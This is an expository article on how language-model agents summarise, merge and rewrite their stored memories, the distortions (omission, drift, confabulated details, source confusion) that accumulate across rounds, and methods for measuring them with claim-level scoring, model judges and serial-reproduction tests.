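# Measuring the distortion that builds up when language model agents rewrite their own memories

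## How an agent's memory gets rewritten and what can go wrong

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads some text, chooses an action such as opening a file or answering a user, and reads the result before choosing again. Some agents work on one task for days or serve one person for months, and they depend on written notes about what happened earlier. The model writes these notes itself, then summarises, merges and replaces them as they pile up. Any of these steps can change the claims in the notes. Measuring the change means comparing the notes with the history, which is the full original record of what the user and the agent said and did.

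Agents need notes because of two limits in the model. The first is that ordinary use does not change a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so a finished conversation leaves no trace in the model. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call such models stateless. The second is that, beyond its weights, the model has only the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. In an example from *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, an agent has to read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly 329,000 tokens in total, before it writes anything. Some current models have room for a million tokens, but recall suffers well before the window is full. The more text a model has in its window, the less accurately it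 recovers any one item, an effect known as context rot.

Developers therefore give the agent a memory store, which is text stored outside the model that the agent rereads in later sessions.

### The memory cycle

LangChain's *Memory API Reference*, the documentation for a memory library called LangMem, describes a typical cycle. A model reads the latest exchange and extracts what seems worth keeping. For example, a user's remark "I prefer dark mode in all my apps" becomes the entry "User prefers dark mode for all applications", which the program stores. When new messages arrive, a search retrieves the stored entries most similar to them, five by default. The model reads these entries alongside the new messages and returns a list of changes, which may add, revise or delete entries. If the user later complains that dark mode hurts their eyes, for instance, the entry about dark mode changes.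 The program applies the changes, and the next exchange starts the cycle again.

Even the first step is a paraphrase, though a harmless one here. After that, the model usually revises an entry without seeing the conversation it came from, working only from the entry itself.

A rewrite is any step in which a model replaces, merges or edits stored text, and a round is one complete pass of rewriting. Compaction is a rewrite within a long task that replaces the working context with a shorter summary so that the task can continue. Consolidation works across tasks and turns the records of several episodes into fewer, more general entries.

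### Overwriting, editing and adding

According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code automatically summarises the conversation when the context window is nearly full, then replaces the conversation with the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a similar feature for developers and includes the default prompt. In it, the model is asked for anything that would help the work continue and warned that the raw history "may not be accessible and will be replaced with this summary". If the window fills again, the model summarises the first summary along with everything since. The procedure has been described as "lossy by design". A remark from the first hour is kept only if the model includes it in every later summary, even those it writes while working on something else.

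File contents survive compaction better than a user's passing remarks. After compacting, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the files it has read or edited, which restores their contents word for word (a file over 5,000 tokens is restored only as a path). A passing remark usually has no copy on disk to re-read.

OpenAI also offers compaction, but returns the result as an encrypted item that it describes as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. A tester cannot compare that item directly with the history, and can only examine it by questioning the model that uses it.

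LangMem edits separate entries instead. A developer can switch insertions, updates and deletions on or off; the basic version allows insertions and updates by default, and the version that manages a database allows all three. Entries that the search does not return stay unchanged, which is an advantage over rewriting the whole text. But when the model edits the others, it may merge two different matters into one entry or delete something that a later task needs. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of memory compression, points out that such a mistake is permanent because the store no longer holds the information needed to undo it. LangMem's database version, however, keeps a history of changes that a developer can use to recover what was lost. LangChain also warns that some models insert too many new entries and others update existing ones too readily.

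Mem0, a memory service for agents, used to edit stored memories but now only adds new ones. In the old version, one model call found candidate facts and a second reconciled them with the store by adding, updating or deleting entries. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) attributes the change to overwrites that sometimes erased key information from the original fact and deletions that sometimes removed things that would have mattered later. Now a single call extracts facts, and each becomes a separate record. According to Mem0's migration guide, *Platform*, when a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both cities with their place in time.

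A record that no model rewrites cannot drift from round to round. But if the extraction step misreads the conversation, the record is wrong from the start and stays in the store alongside any later correction. The store also keeps growing, so the agent relies more on search to find the right record. Even recent papers can describe Mem0's older design, as Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) do when they call it a system that updates and deletes.

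A second agent can also rewrite the main agent's memory in the background, while the main agent does something else. Letta (2025), a company that builds agents with lasting memory, introduced this as sleep-time compute. In Letta's *Sleep-time agents*, the second agent runs by default after every five steps of the main one and writes into blocks of text with a character limit. At that rate, the memory of an agent that takes a thousand steps goes through 200 rounds of rewriting. The current version, described in Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, is called dreaming and starts after a chosen number of steps or whenever the agent compacts its context.

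Anthropic has a feature of the same name. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that reads an existing store together with the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing contradicted entries with the latest value. Background work can therefore either edit files, as Letta's agents do, or rebuild the store, as Anthropic's job does. Both systems keep the earlier state available, which makes it easier to compare one round with the next. Letta keeps memory files under version control, and Anthropic's job never modifies the store it started from. The transcripts are a further safeguard in Anthropic's job because they let the model check an entry against the history for the sessions that the developer includes.

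### One memory through four rounds

A made-up example shows how the errors arise. In March, a user named Dana tells an agent that the accountant needs the payroll file by 14 April, as a CSV, without the contractors. The agent replies that a monthly export might save some work, and Dana moves on without answering. This history contains five claims, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own: the accountant needs the file, the deadline is 14 April, the format is CSV, the file excludes contractors, and the agent suggested a monthly export. The agent keeps the history in one short summary and rewrites it four times, each time working only from the previous version.

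| Round | Text in the memory store |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dana's accountant needs the payroll file as a CSV by 14 April. Agent suggested a monthly export. |
| 2 | Payroll CSV due to Dana's accountant in mid-April. Monthly export suggested. |
| 3 | Payroll CSV due to Dana's accountant on 15 April, by email. Monthly export suggested. |
| 4 | Dana asked for a monthly payroll CSV, emailed to the accountant on the 15th. |

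The contractors disappear from the summary in round 1, so an agent that prepares the file from it will include them. This is an omission, a claim in the history that is missing from the memory. Every summary omits things, and most omissions do no harm. But the model decides what to drop before anyone knows the next question, a problem that Colaco and Lahjouji put at the centre of their survey.

The change in the date is an example of drift, which is a change in a stored claim's meaning over successive rounds with no new evidence to justify it. "Mid-April" is a fair paraphrase of 14 April, and 15 April is a fair reading of "mid-April", so someone who compared each version only with the one before it might accept both, even though the date in the file is now a day later than the date in the history. If Dana had written in the meantime to say that the accountant would accept the 15th, the new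 date would be a correct update. A tester therefore needs to know what the history contained at each rewrite.

The phrase "by email" in round 3 is a confabulated detail, meaning a specific claim in the memory that nothing in the history supports. It may be true, since accountants do get files by email, but it still counts as an error because the agent had no grounds for it.

In round 4, the agent's own suggestion has become Dana's request. This is source confusion, which means attributing a remembered claim to the wrong origin. Round 2 made this error easier by dropping the word "agent". The round 4 sentence also turns a single deadline into a monthly one, which is more drift. Because real errors overlap like this, it helps to score each claim separately instead of grading a whole summary as right or wrong.

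All four errors are distortions, or mismatches between the memory and the history. A memory can also be stale, which means it no longer matches the world. Suppose the store still listed the deadline as 14 April, but the accountant then moved it to the 20th in a phone call the agent has no record of. The memory would match the history exactly and still be out of date. Better summarising cannot prevent this, because the agent needs new information, or at least a sign that the entry is old.

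In a retrieval failure, the right record is in the store but the agent does not find it. This can matter a great deal when the store only grows, as Mem0's does. On BEAM, a memory test with conversations of up to 10 million tokens, Mem0 scored 64.1 overall at 1 million tokens and 48.6 at 10 million. The company's explanation is that similar content recurs, and the search cannot always tell the correct entry from near matches. On questions that required resolving a contradiction, Mem0 scored 35.7 even at 1 million tokens.

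These problems look alike to the user because the agent gives a wrong answer in each case. Telling them apart requires inspecting the memory store. If the relevant entry is correct, the fault is in the search or in how the model used the entry. If the entry is wrong, the history shows whether it was altered or became outdated.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, also distinguish distortion from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when developers train a model's weights on new tasks. In their experiments the weights never changed and the tasks could stay the same, but the stored lessons still got worse. The model merged unrelated kinds of task, made rules too general and confidently wrote down wrong procedures.

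### Why later sessions take the text at its word

An agent that starts a new session with Dana's round 4 summary has very little to check it against. In Claude Code, saved memory loads into the context before the user types anything. After a compaction through Anthropic's developer interface, the model no longer reads the messages that came before the summary. The summary does not mark which of its sentences repeat a user's words and which began as the model's guesses.

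Memory systems sometimes make it harder to tell what the user said from what the agent said or inferred. LangChain's sample code places stored entries under the heading "Memories from the user", although the model that extracted them read both sides of the conversation. Mem0 now gives facts that the agent generated the same weight as facts from the user. Its example is an agent's statement that it has booked a flight for 3 March, which is useful to remember only if the booking went through. The older default instructions for Letta's background agent included "make inferences based on the memory", according to a post on the company's forum titled *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, and an inference looks like any other entry once it is stored.

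Lam and colleagues contrast this with an agent that only searches a fixed set of documents. There, a mistake affects only one retrieval, whereas in a store that the agent rewrites, mistakes persist and add up. Colaco and Lahjouji predict that error grows faster than the number of summaries, because a stored mistake influences what the agent retrieves and therefore what goes into the next summary. They expect error to stay level if the agent can return to archived originals. They also observe that hardly anyone measures repeated compaction. The reasoning so far rests mostly on how the software works, and experiments are needed to show how readily agents act on a false entry.

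### Why developers rewrite anyway

The most obvious reason to rewrite memory is to use fewer tokens. Mem0 reports using under 7,000 tokens per query, compared with more than 25,000 for methods that give the model the full conversation. Rewriting also uses tokens, so Letta advises against running its background agent much more often than every five or ten steps.

Agents also rewrite their memories because space is limited. As Colaco and Lahjouji note, an unlimited archive does not help an agent that can read only a few thousand tokens of it at a time. An agent could keep only the most recent turns, but it would then lose everything older, including instructions that still apply. Memory stores also deteriorate if nobody tidies them. Anthropic gives the build-up of duplicates, contradictions and stale entries as the reason for its dreaming feature.

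Another reason to consolidate memories is that some useful knowledge is not in any single record. Mem0 gives the example of a user who orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months. Eight entries reading "Ordered pad thai on Friday" can answer a question about a particular date, but they don't help in choosing a place for dinner until consolidation draws the general conclusion. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, whose agents used dreaming to carry file-type workarounds and similar lessons from one session to the next. This is weak evidence about how much the rewriting itself contributed, because it is a customer's figure in a product announcement that doesn't describe the comparison. Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments mostly count against constant consolidation,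 still see a need for some of it, because raw histories grow without limit and are hard to recombine for a new problem. They recommend keeping the original episodes as evidence and consolidating selectively instead of after every interaction.

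## Scoring a memory against the record it came from

If an agent keeps its original history, a tester can also check its memories against that history. The tester splits a stored memory into parts and searches the history for evidence supporting each one. The memory passes only if every part is supported. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, built the auditing framework DerivAudit on this rule. One of their examples is the sentence "The user moved to Boston because of the new job".

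### Splitting and labelling one memory

The sentence contains two claims, that the user moved to Boston and that the user has a new job. The word "because" adds a relation between them. An easily overlooked qualification is that the sentence presents the move and the job as having happened, when they might only have been plans. Suppose the user wrote in March, "I started at the hospital on Monday, my first new job in ten years", and in May, "We live in Boston now, and it's lovely to be near my sister". The labels would then be as follows.

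| Part of the memory | Evidence in the history | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The user moved to Boston | The remark in May | Supported |
| The user has a new job | The remark in March | Supported |
| Both have already happened | Both remarks describe past events | Supported |
| The job was the reason for the move | None; the user mentions only a sister | Insufficient evidence |

The memory fails, although three of its four parts match the record. Averaging the parts would give it 75%, a poor measure of the harm it could do. If the user later lost the job, an agent relying on this memory might suggest leaving Boston, based on the one part that nobody said.

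DerivAudit derives its four labels from three yes-or-no questions, which ask whether a part of a memory has a definite meaning when the memory is read alone, whether any passages in the history establish it, and whether any establish the opposite. A part with a definite meaning is supported if passages only establish it, contradicted if they only establish the opposite, and short of evidence if they do neither. The label "ambiguous" covers parts with no definite meaning and parts for which the history supports both the claim and its opposite. Asking about support and contradiction separately keeps a gap in the history from counting as evidence against a claim. It also makes the labels more stable when the instructions are reworded. In Liu and Zhao's test, answers to the separate questions had a stability of 0.81 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for labels that the annotating model chose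 directly.

Scoring uses only the history available when the memory was written. If the user explains in June that the job was the reason after all, the memory written in May was still a guess. A move to Chicago in July would make the memory stale but would not add a distortion. Earlier memories do not count as independent evidence, because a false entry could then be used to support its own copies.

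The all-or-nothing rule penalizes long memories. If each part independently has a 95% chance of being right, a memory with four parts passes 81% of the time and one with ten parts passes 60% of the time. Consolidation often produces longer entries, so the pass rate could fall from one round to the next even if the model's accuracy on each part stayed the same.

### Measures for each round

To follow a memory through many rounds, it is therefore better to count claims than whole memories, with relations and qualifications counted as claims of their own. Before the first rewrite, the tester lists the claims in the history that the memory ought to keep. After round *k*, the tester looks for each of them in the memory. An original claim is intact if the memory still contains all of it, weakened if the memory has a vaguer version that the history supports, changed if the memory has a version that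 the history does not support, and missing if the memory has nothing that corresponds to it. The tester then works in the other direction, splitting the memory into claims and checking each one against the history. This gives three measures:

- Survival: Sₖ = intact original claims ÷ all original claims
- Unsupported share: Uₖ = stored claims that the history does not support ÷ all stored claims
- Changed share: Cₖ = changed original claims ÷ original claims that still have a counterpart in the memory

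A changed claim raises Uₖ as well as Cₖ, because the record doesn't support the altered version. A confabulated detail raises only Uₖ, because it isn't an altered version of an original claim.

The omission rate has to be the share of claims in the history (what the user and the agent said) that are missing from the memory, and the addition rate has to be the share of claims in the memory that are absent from the history. Checking only the claims in the memory would miss every omission, so even an empty memory would appear to have none, and checking only the claims in the history would miss every addition. Dividing additions by the size of the history would also make three false sentences look trivial after a long conversation and serious after a short one, even though the agent reads the same three sentences either way.

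The history behind Dana's payroll summary, from the previous section, contained five claims: the recipient, the deadline, the format, the exclusion of contractors and the agent's suggestion. The four versions of the summary score as follows.

| Round | Survival Sₖ | Unsupported share Uₖ | Changed share Cₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 2 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
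| 3 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 4 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Survival halves in round 2 because two claims are weakened. The date becomes "mid-April", and the suggestion is no longer attributed to anyone. The history still supports both weakened claims, so the other two measures stay at zero. Round 3 introduces the unsupported claims about the date and the email, and round 4 adds Dana's supposed request.

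Survival stays at 40% from round 2 onwards, so a tester who tracked only survival would think the memory had stabilized. A tester who checked only whether the record supported each claim would have passed round 2, even though the memory lost details in that round that later rounds filled in wrongly. Weakened claims are therefore worth reporting, though testers can reasonably count them in the changed share if they do so in every round.

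The tester has to update the list of original claims whenever new information enters the history. The method of splitting text into claims should stay the same in every round. If a model splits a sentence into three claims in round 1 but leaves it whole in round 4, that difference alone will change all three measures.

### Embedding similarity as a shortcut

All this takes a lot of judgements. Lam and colleagues propose a measure of drift that takes none. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content point in similar directions. In their framework for governing agent memory, called SSGM, drift is the distance between the embedding of the current memory M and the embedding of the original record K:

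δ(M, K) = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here E is the embedding model and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lam and colleagues illustrate drift with a user who likes "mild spicy food" but is recorded two summaries later as someone who "loves very spicy food". They did not test whether the formula would detect this change.

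To be useful, the formula should change the score more for a dropped "probably" or a changed date than for a harmless rewording. It often fails to do this with hedges. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared the sentence "Global warming is real" with several others, using MPNet, a strong embedding model. The similarity was 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real" and 0.81 for "Global warming is a hoax". The SSGM formula would therefore give the emphatic agreement a higher drift score (0.22) than the denial (0.19).

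Truong and colleagues trained a version of the model that handles negation much better and gives the hoax sentence a score of 0.39. But their training data treats "I will probably go to school" as a match for "I will go to school", so the model learns to score them as similar. That makes sense for separating both from "I will not go", but it doesn't help detect a missing "probably".

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had language models edit 400 scientific findings to change only the expressed certainty, usually by altering two to four words. They then used embedding similarity to check that the sentences had otherwise kept their meaning, and the median was close to 1. This suited their purpose, but it also means that changing only the certainty barely affects the score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two versions of a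 long sentence about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", and 0.98 when one of the sentences was negated.

The evidence on dates is less direct. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On four-digit numbers they did no better than chance. Deng and colleagues left dates out because comparing them is more complex. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, found that embedding-based search systems match topics well but times poorly. Adding a separate component for dates improved the ranking of results for every embedding model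 they tried.

Embeddings do catch some small changes, though. In *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025), a small model called MiniLM got every item right when sentences differed by a negation, and every item wrong when they differed minimally in duration. Before using embeddings, a tester should try the chosen model on sentence pairs that differ in one relevant detail and on pairs that are only reworded.

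Hassani and colleagues train their system with a score that works better for dates. They convert each date expression into an interval of days, replace the interval with a bell curve of the same mean and variance, and compare two curves using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the direction of comparison. They then rescale the result so that 1 means a perfect match. If "mid-April" means 11 to 20 April, changing Dana's deadline from 14 April to "mid-April" scores 0.34, and changing it from 14 April to 15 April scores 0.14. Changing "mid-April" to 14 April scores only 0.02, because the new text is more precise than the old text justifies. A vague but true date thus scores higher than a precise but wrong one, and invented precision scores lowest. Cosine similarity cannot distinguish losing precision from inventing it, because it gives the same value in both directions.

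Lam and colleagues also offer a theorem about how drift accumulates. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the drift after T rewrites is at most T × ε. If the agent corrects its memory against the original record every N rewrites, the drift stays below roughly N × ε, however long the agent runs. The theorem assumes that the correction works, and it holds only if ε is the increase in distance from the original, because the cosine distances between successive versions do not add up to the total distance. Suppose two rewrites each turn the memory's vector by 30 degrees in the same direction. Each version is 0.13 away from the one before, but the second is 0.50 away from the original, nearly twice the sum of the two steps. Comparing each version only with the previous one can therefore understate drift even when the embedding works well.

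### An audit of 400 memories

Liu and Zhao applied claim-level scoring to 400 memories written by language models, with no planted errors. Half came from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem-Medium, two collections of long conversations used to test agent memory. Each memory had citations, the passages that the model gave as its sources.

The annotating models labelled every memory twice. The first time, they saw only the cited passages. The second time, they also saw up to 12 passages that a keyword search had found in the conversation before the memory was written, with a limit of 16 passages in all. The passages appeared in chronological order, with no sign of which ones were cited.

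| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Citations insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of these that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Supported after the wider search | 79.5% | 77.0% |

After the wider search, 17–21% of the memories were still unsupported. Checking only the citations would have given more than twice that percentage, because most of the apparent errors were sound memories with wrong citations.

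Checking a memory against the wider history can also reveal a mistake that isn't apparent from the cited passages. In one conversation, Tim says that he is learning the violin and, elsewhere, that he has been playing the piano again for about four months. In the stored memory, he has been learning the violin for about four months. Annotators passed this memory when they saw the cited passages but failed it when they saw more of the conversation.

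Even 16 passages are only part of a long conversation, so the search may have missed support for some of the memories that failed. Liu and Zhao deal with the clearest cases by leaving a memory unresolved if the search hit its limit, and 391 of the 400 received a settled label. Still, about one in five contained something unsupported, which is striking for memories that had only just been written. Liu and Zhao also followed memories through repeated rewriting, which a later section covers.

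### Why verifiers let false memories through

One remedy is to have a second model check each memory before the agent stores it. Liu and Zhao tested this with three open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B, on the 391 memories with settled labels, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. The table shows the share of the 78 unsupported memories that each model accepted.

| Verifier | Citations only | Wider history | Wider history and a list of parts to check |
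|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

Even in the best case, the verifier let through well over half of the unsupported memories. Giving it more history made its results worse for Gemma and Llama. Qwen's improvement from the first column to the last could easily be chance, since it is based on only 78 memories (p = 0.24).

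More history helped the verifiers accept valid memories whose citations were incomplete. Gemma accepted 58.0% of these when given only the citations and 95.5% when given more of the history. The extra passages therefore made the verifiers more likely to accept true memories and, in two cases out of three, more likely to accept false ones too.

To find out why, Liu and Zhao built 280 examples in 70 matched families. Each family contains a valid and an invalid case, and each case appears once with the relevant evidence in one place and once with it spread over several passages. In the invalid cases with spread-out evidence, each part of the memory is plausible, but nothing establishes the relation between the parts. The Boston sentence would be such a case if the job came up in one conversation and the move in another. Qwen caught only 8.6% of these cases when it judged the memory as a whole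 and 11.4% when it had a list of parts to check. Rejecting every memory that draws on several passages would not solve the problem, because many valid memories do so too. In the natural audit, 25 of the 107 LoCoMo memories that the citations supported needed several passages together. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox.

Two further tests suggest that plausible passages misled the verifier, and that it hadn't just lost track of distant ones. When Liu and Zhao removed all the evidence for a valid memory, the verifier changed its verdict in 88–100% of cases, so it had been using the evidence. When they replaced the plausible passages for the invalid memories with irrelevant ones of the same length and in the same position, acceptance fell from 65–88% to 0–10%.

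A common way to check a memory is to split it into its smallest facts and check them one by one, but this can miss unsupported relations between facts. In the earlier example, the move and the job would each pass, but the "because" linking them would go unchecked. In a separate set of 512 examples, Qwen caught 16.5% of unsupported relations this way and Gemma caught none, compared with 60.8% and 93.7% when they judged the memory whole. Liu and Zhao prove more generally that once splitting has removed a relation, the verifier must give the same score to two memories that differ only in that relation, because its inputs are identical.

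Listing the relation as a separate part is necessary but not always enough. When relations were included and each part was checked on its own, Gemma caught 98.7% of the unsupported relations and Qwen only 29.1%. A sensible precaution is to ask at the end whether the memory asserts anything beyond the listed parts.

Adding more checks can make a verifier reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao took supported memories and asked verifiers to confirm extra statements known to be true, without changing the memories or the evidence. With four extra statements, acceptance of these valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% for Llama. Qwen's acceptance hardly changed (99.4% to 98.1%), although its confidence dropped in nearly every case. Rejecting valid memories matters because, in Liu and Zhao's later tests, a missing memory led to wrong answers about as often as a distorted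 one. A tester should therefore report how many valid memories a check rejects as well as how many false ones it catches.

### How far to trust a model judge

Models also produced the labels in the audit. Two instances labelled each memory independently, and an adjudicator settled disagreements without knowing which instance had given which answer. People then reviewed a sample and agreed with 96.0% of the labels in it.

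That is encouraging, but Liu and Zhao give neither the sample size nor a figure corrected for chance. If people had reviewed 50 memories and agreed on 48, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%. The correction matters because most memories are supported, so two careless reviewers who nearly always answer "supported" will nearly always agree. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both sides call 80% of the memories supported, 96% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.88. If they call 95% supported, the same agreement gives only 0.58. Overall agreement is also almost no evidence of whether the judge can recognise a contradiction, because contradictions are so rare. In a part of the audit where Liu and Zhao counted labels one by one, 4 out of 631 were "contradicted".

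Human judgments are also imperfect, particularly on certainty. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty, and agreement among them was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini, used as a judge, correlated better with the average human judgment than a typical individual did (0.47 against 0.34). For this kind of label, averaging several people's judgments is better than relying on one person's.

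Belem and colleagues got better results when they showed a model both texts together than when they asked it to rate the certainty of each text separately. With separate ratings, the typical difference was about zero, even for pairs whose certainty they had deliberately altered. When showing the texts together, they asked twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the model's choice changed.

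Judges do worse still when they have to explain an error. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) had models label failures in which an agent seemed to have lost track of a changing fact. The judges could agree on whether the agent had lost track, but their agreement on the mechanism was near zero, and human annotators tended to find fewer such failures than the models did. It seems wise to have judges label how the memory differs from the history, and to look for causes by experiment.

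One way to validate a judge is to plant errors and count how many it finds. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) compared planted errors with real ones in a personal archive that AI agents edited every day. Three Claude models each searched the documentation three times for outdated or wrong statements, of which 47 were real errors and 20 were planted.

| Model | Real errors found | Planted errors found |
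|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

Anyone who relied on the planted errors would have greatly overestimated all three models. The true gap may be larger, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47 real errors, which suggests that those 22 were among the easier ones. The models were good at spotting dead file paths and mismatched schedules, which another file plainly contradicted, but they found a planted change to a deadline in only 3 of 9 attempts. The test covered one archive and mostly checked for staleness, but its lesson also applies to distortion. A validation set should consist mainly of real rewrites labelled by people, with planted errors added for types too rare to find otherwise.

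Once people have labelled such a set, it can be used to correct the judge's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that comes from medical screening:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of memories that the judge labels as supported, q₁ is the share of truly supported memories that it labels as supported, q₀ is the share of unsupported memories that it labels as unsupported, and θ is the corrected estimate.

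The Qwen verifier with the wider history and the list of parts accepted 90.7% of supported memories and rejected 23.1% of unsupported ones. When 80% of memories are truly supported, a judge with these rates approves 88% of all memories. If repeated rewriting then brought the true share down to 60%, it would still approve 85%, so a loss of 20 points would look like a loss of about 3. The formula corrects this by dividing by 0.138, which also makes any random error in p about seven times larger. A better judge needs less correction. For one that accepts 90% of correct items and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human labels can be enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. That figure assumes independent items, but memories from a single run are not independent, so the interval should come from resampling whole runs.

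The formula also works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate everywhere. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a comparison of models in biology where the judge's accuracy differed between models, and several correction methods picked the wrong winner with high confidence. The judge's accuracy could also differ between rounds, since late memories tend to be shorter and vaguer than early ones and may be harder to judge. People should therefore label some memories from both early and late rounds, so that the tester can estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for each.

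## Passing a text along a chain of rewrites

Scores for a single round are most useful when a tester can produce many rounds under controlled conditions. Psychologists have done this with people since 1932, when Frederic Bartlett described two designs in chapters titled *Experiments on Remembering*. Both produce a series of versions of a text to compare with the original, but they differ in what each new version starts from.

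### Bartlett's two designs

In repeated reproduction, one person studies a story, a passage of argument or a simple drawing and then reproduces it several times over days, months or years. In serial reproduction, only the first person sees the original, and each later person reproduces the previous person's version, as in the game of telephone.

Bartlett's best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale that struck his English readers as disjointed. When retelling it, they left things out and made the story more ordinary, turning canoes into boats and supplying reasons for events the tale leaves unexplained. Bartlett printed sample reproductions without totals, so the size of the effect was unclear, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his results with repeated reproduction.

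Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, closely followed Bartlett's procedure and replicated his results. Their participants recalled the story after 15 minutes and again after a week, and as many as possible recalled it again after six months. They forgot more as time passed, and distortions made up a growing share of what they still recalled. At the long delays, they also added statements that were not in the story.

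Repetition can also improve memory. *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* (1992) found that people recall more from one test to the next when the tests are close together, even with "The War of the Ghosts", and forget when the tests are far apart. Several tests soon after study also greatly improved recall a week later. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that Bartlett never held that remembering is always inaccurate, although later psychologists often credit him with that view.

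*Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared the two designs using lists whose words all relate to one missing word. Recall of the studied words stayed constant when the same person kept recalling them, but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. People falsely recalled the missing words at a steady rate in both designs, so false words made up a growing share of the lists passed from person to person. As an agent's memory shrinks, the share of unsupported claims can likewise grow even if their number doesn't, so a tester should report both.

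### Which design fits an agent

A model that sees only its last summary is in the same position as the fifth person in a chain, who has read only the fourth person's version. This is true even though the same model usually does every rewrite, because its weights do not change and it has nothing else to draw on. A person who recalls a story repeatedly still has some memory of the original, however faded, and can draw on it at each attempt.

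Serial reproduction therefore better matches an agent that compacts its context or edits stored entries without access to the conversation they came from. A system that rereads the transcripts, as Anthropic's dreaming feature does, is closer to repeated reproduction, with the advantage that a transcript, unlike a person's memory, does not degrade.

An agent's rewrites differ from Bartlett's chains in two ways. His participants wrote from memory, whereas a model has the previous version in its context window and could copy it word for word. When a claim disappears, it is usually because of how the model selects or phrases content. Human chains also pass through people with different habits, while an agent tends to use one model and one prompt throughout. If that model has a slight bias toward round numbers, the bias pushes in the same direction in every round.

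### The basic test

To test agents with the serial design, a tester plants perhaps 40 known claims throughout a history, covering dates, numbers, exclusions, hedges and who said what. The values should be hard to guess, such as a retry limit of 7 rather than 3. Because 3 is a common default, a model that has lost the number may guess it correctly, and the claim will seem to have survived.

The tester then holds the model, rewriting prompt, temperature and length limit constant, runs the rewrites, and saves and scores every version. Using four experimental arms lets the tester find the source of a loss.

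| Arm | What the model has when it answers |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | The full history, in its context window |
| One-pass rewriting | A summary written directly from the full history |
| Repeated rewriting | A memory rewritten *k* times, each time from the previous version |
| Raw-record control | Passages that a search finds in the original history |

Suppose the model answers 98% of questions correctly with no rewriting, 80% after one pass, 60% after repeated rewriting and 90% with the raw-record control. Reading and answering account for 2 points of error, shortening for another 18 and repetition for 20 more. Searching the raw records lowers accuracy by 8 points compared with having the whole history in view. Shortening and repetition can only be separated this way if the one-pass summary is as long as the repeatedly rewritten memory. If that memory shrinks from 500 words to 300, the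 tester needs a new one-pass summary of 300 words.

The simplest version is a closed chain, in which no new information arrives between rounds, so any change in the memory comes from the rewriting. Real agents also receive new messages, which leave less room for old claims. A tester can add such messages in a second version. Claims then enter at different times, so the tester can plot the share that survive against the number of rewrites they have been through. Both versions need many separate chains, because one bad rewrite can affect every claim in a memory at once.

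### Constant loss, settling and rising loss

The simplest model of a chain assumes that every claim has the same chance *s* of surviving each round and that lost claims never return. Survival after *k* rounds is then:

Sₖ = sᵏ

If each rewrite keeps 97% of a text's claims, 74% are left after 10 rounds and 22% after 50. To keep 90% of the claims through 200 rounds, an agent would have to keep 99.95% of them in each round. At that rate, a text with 100 claims would lose about one every 19 rounds, so a test of a single round would usually show no loss.

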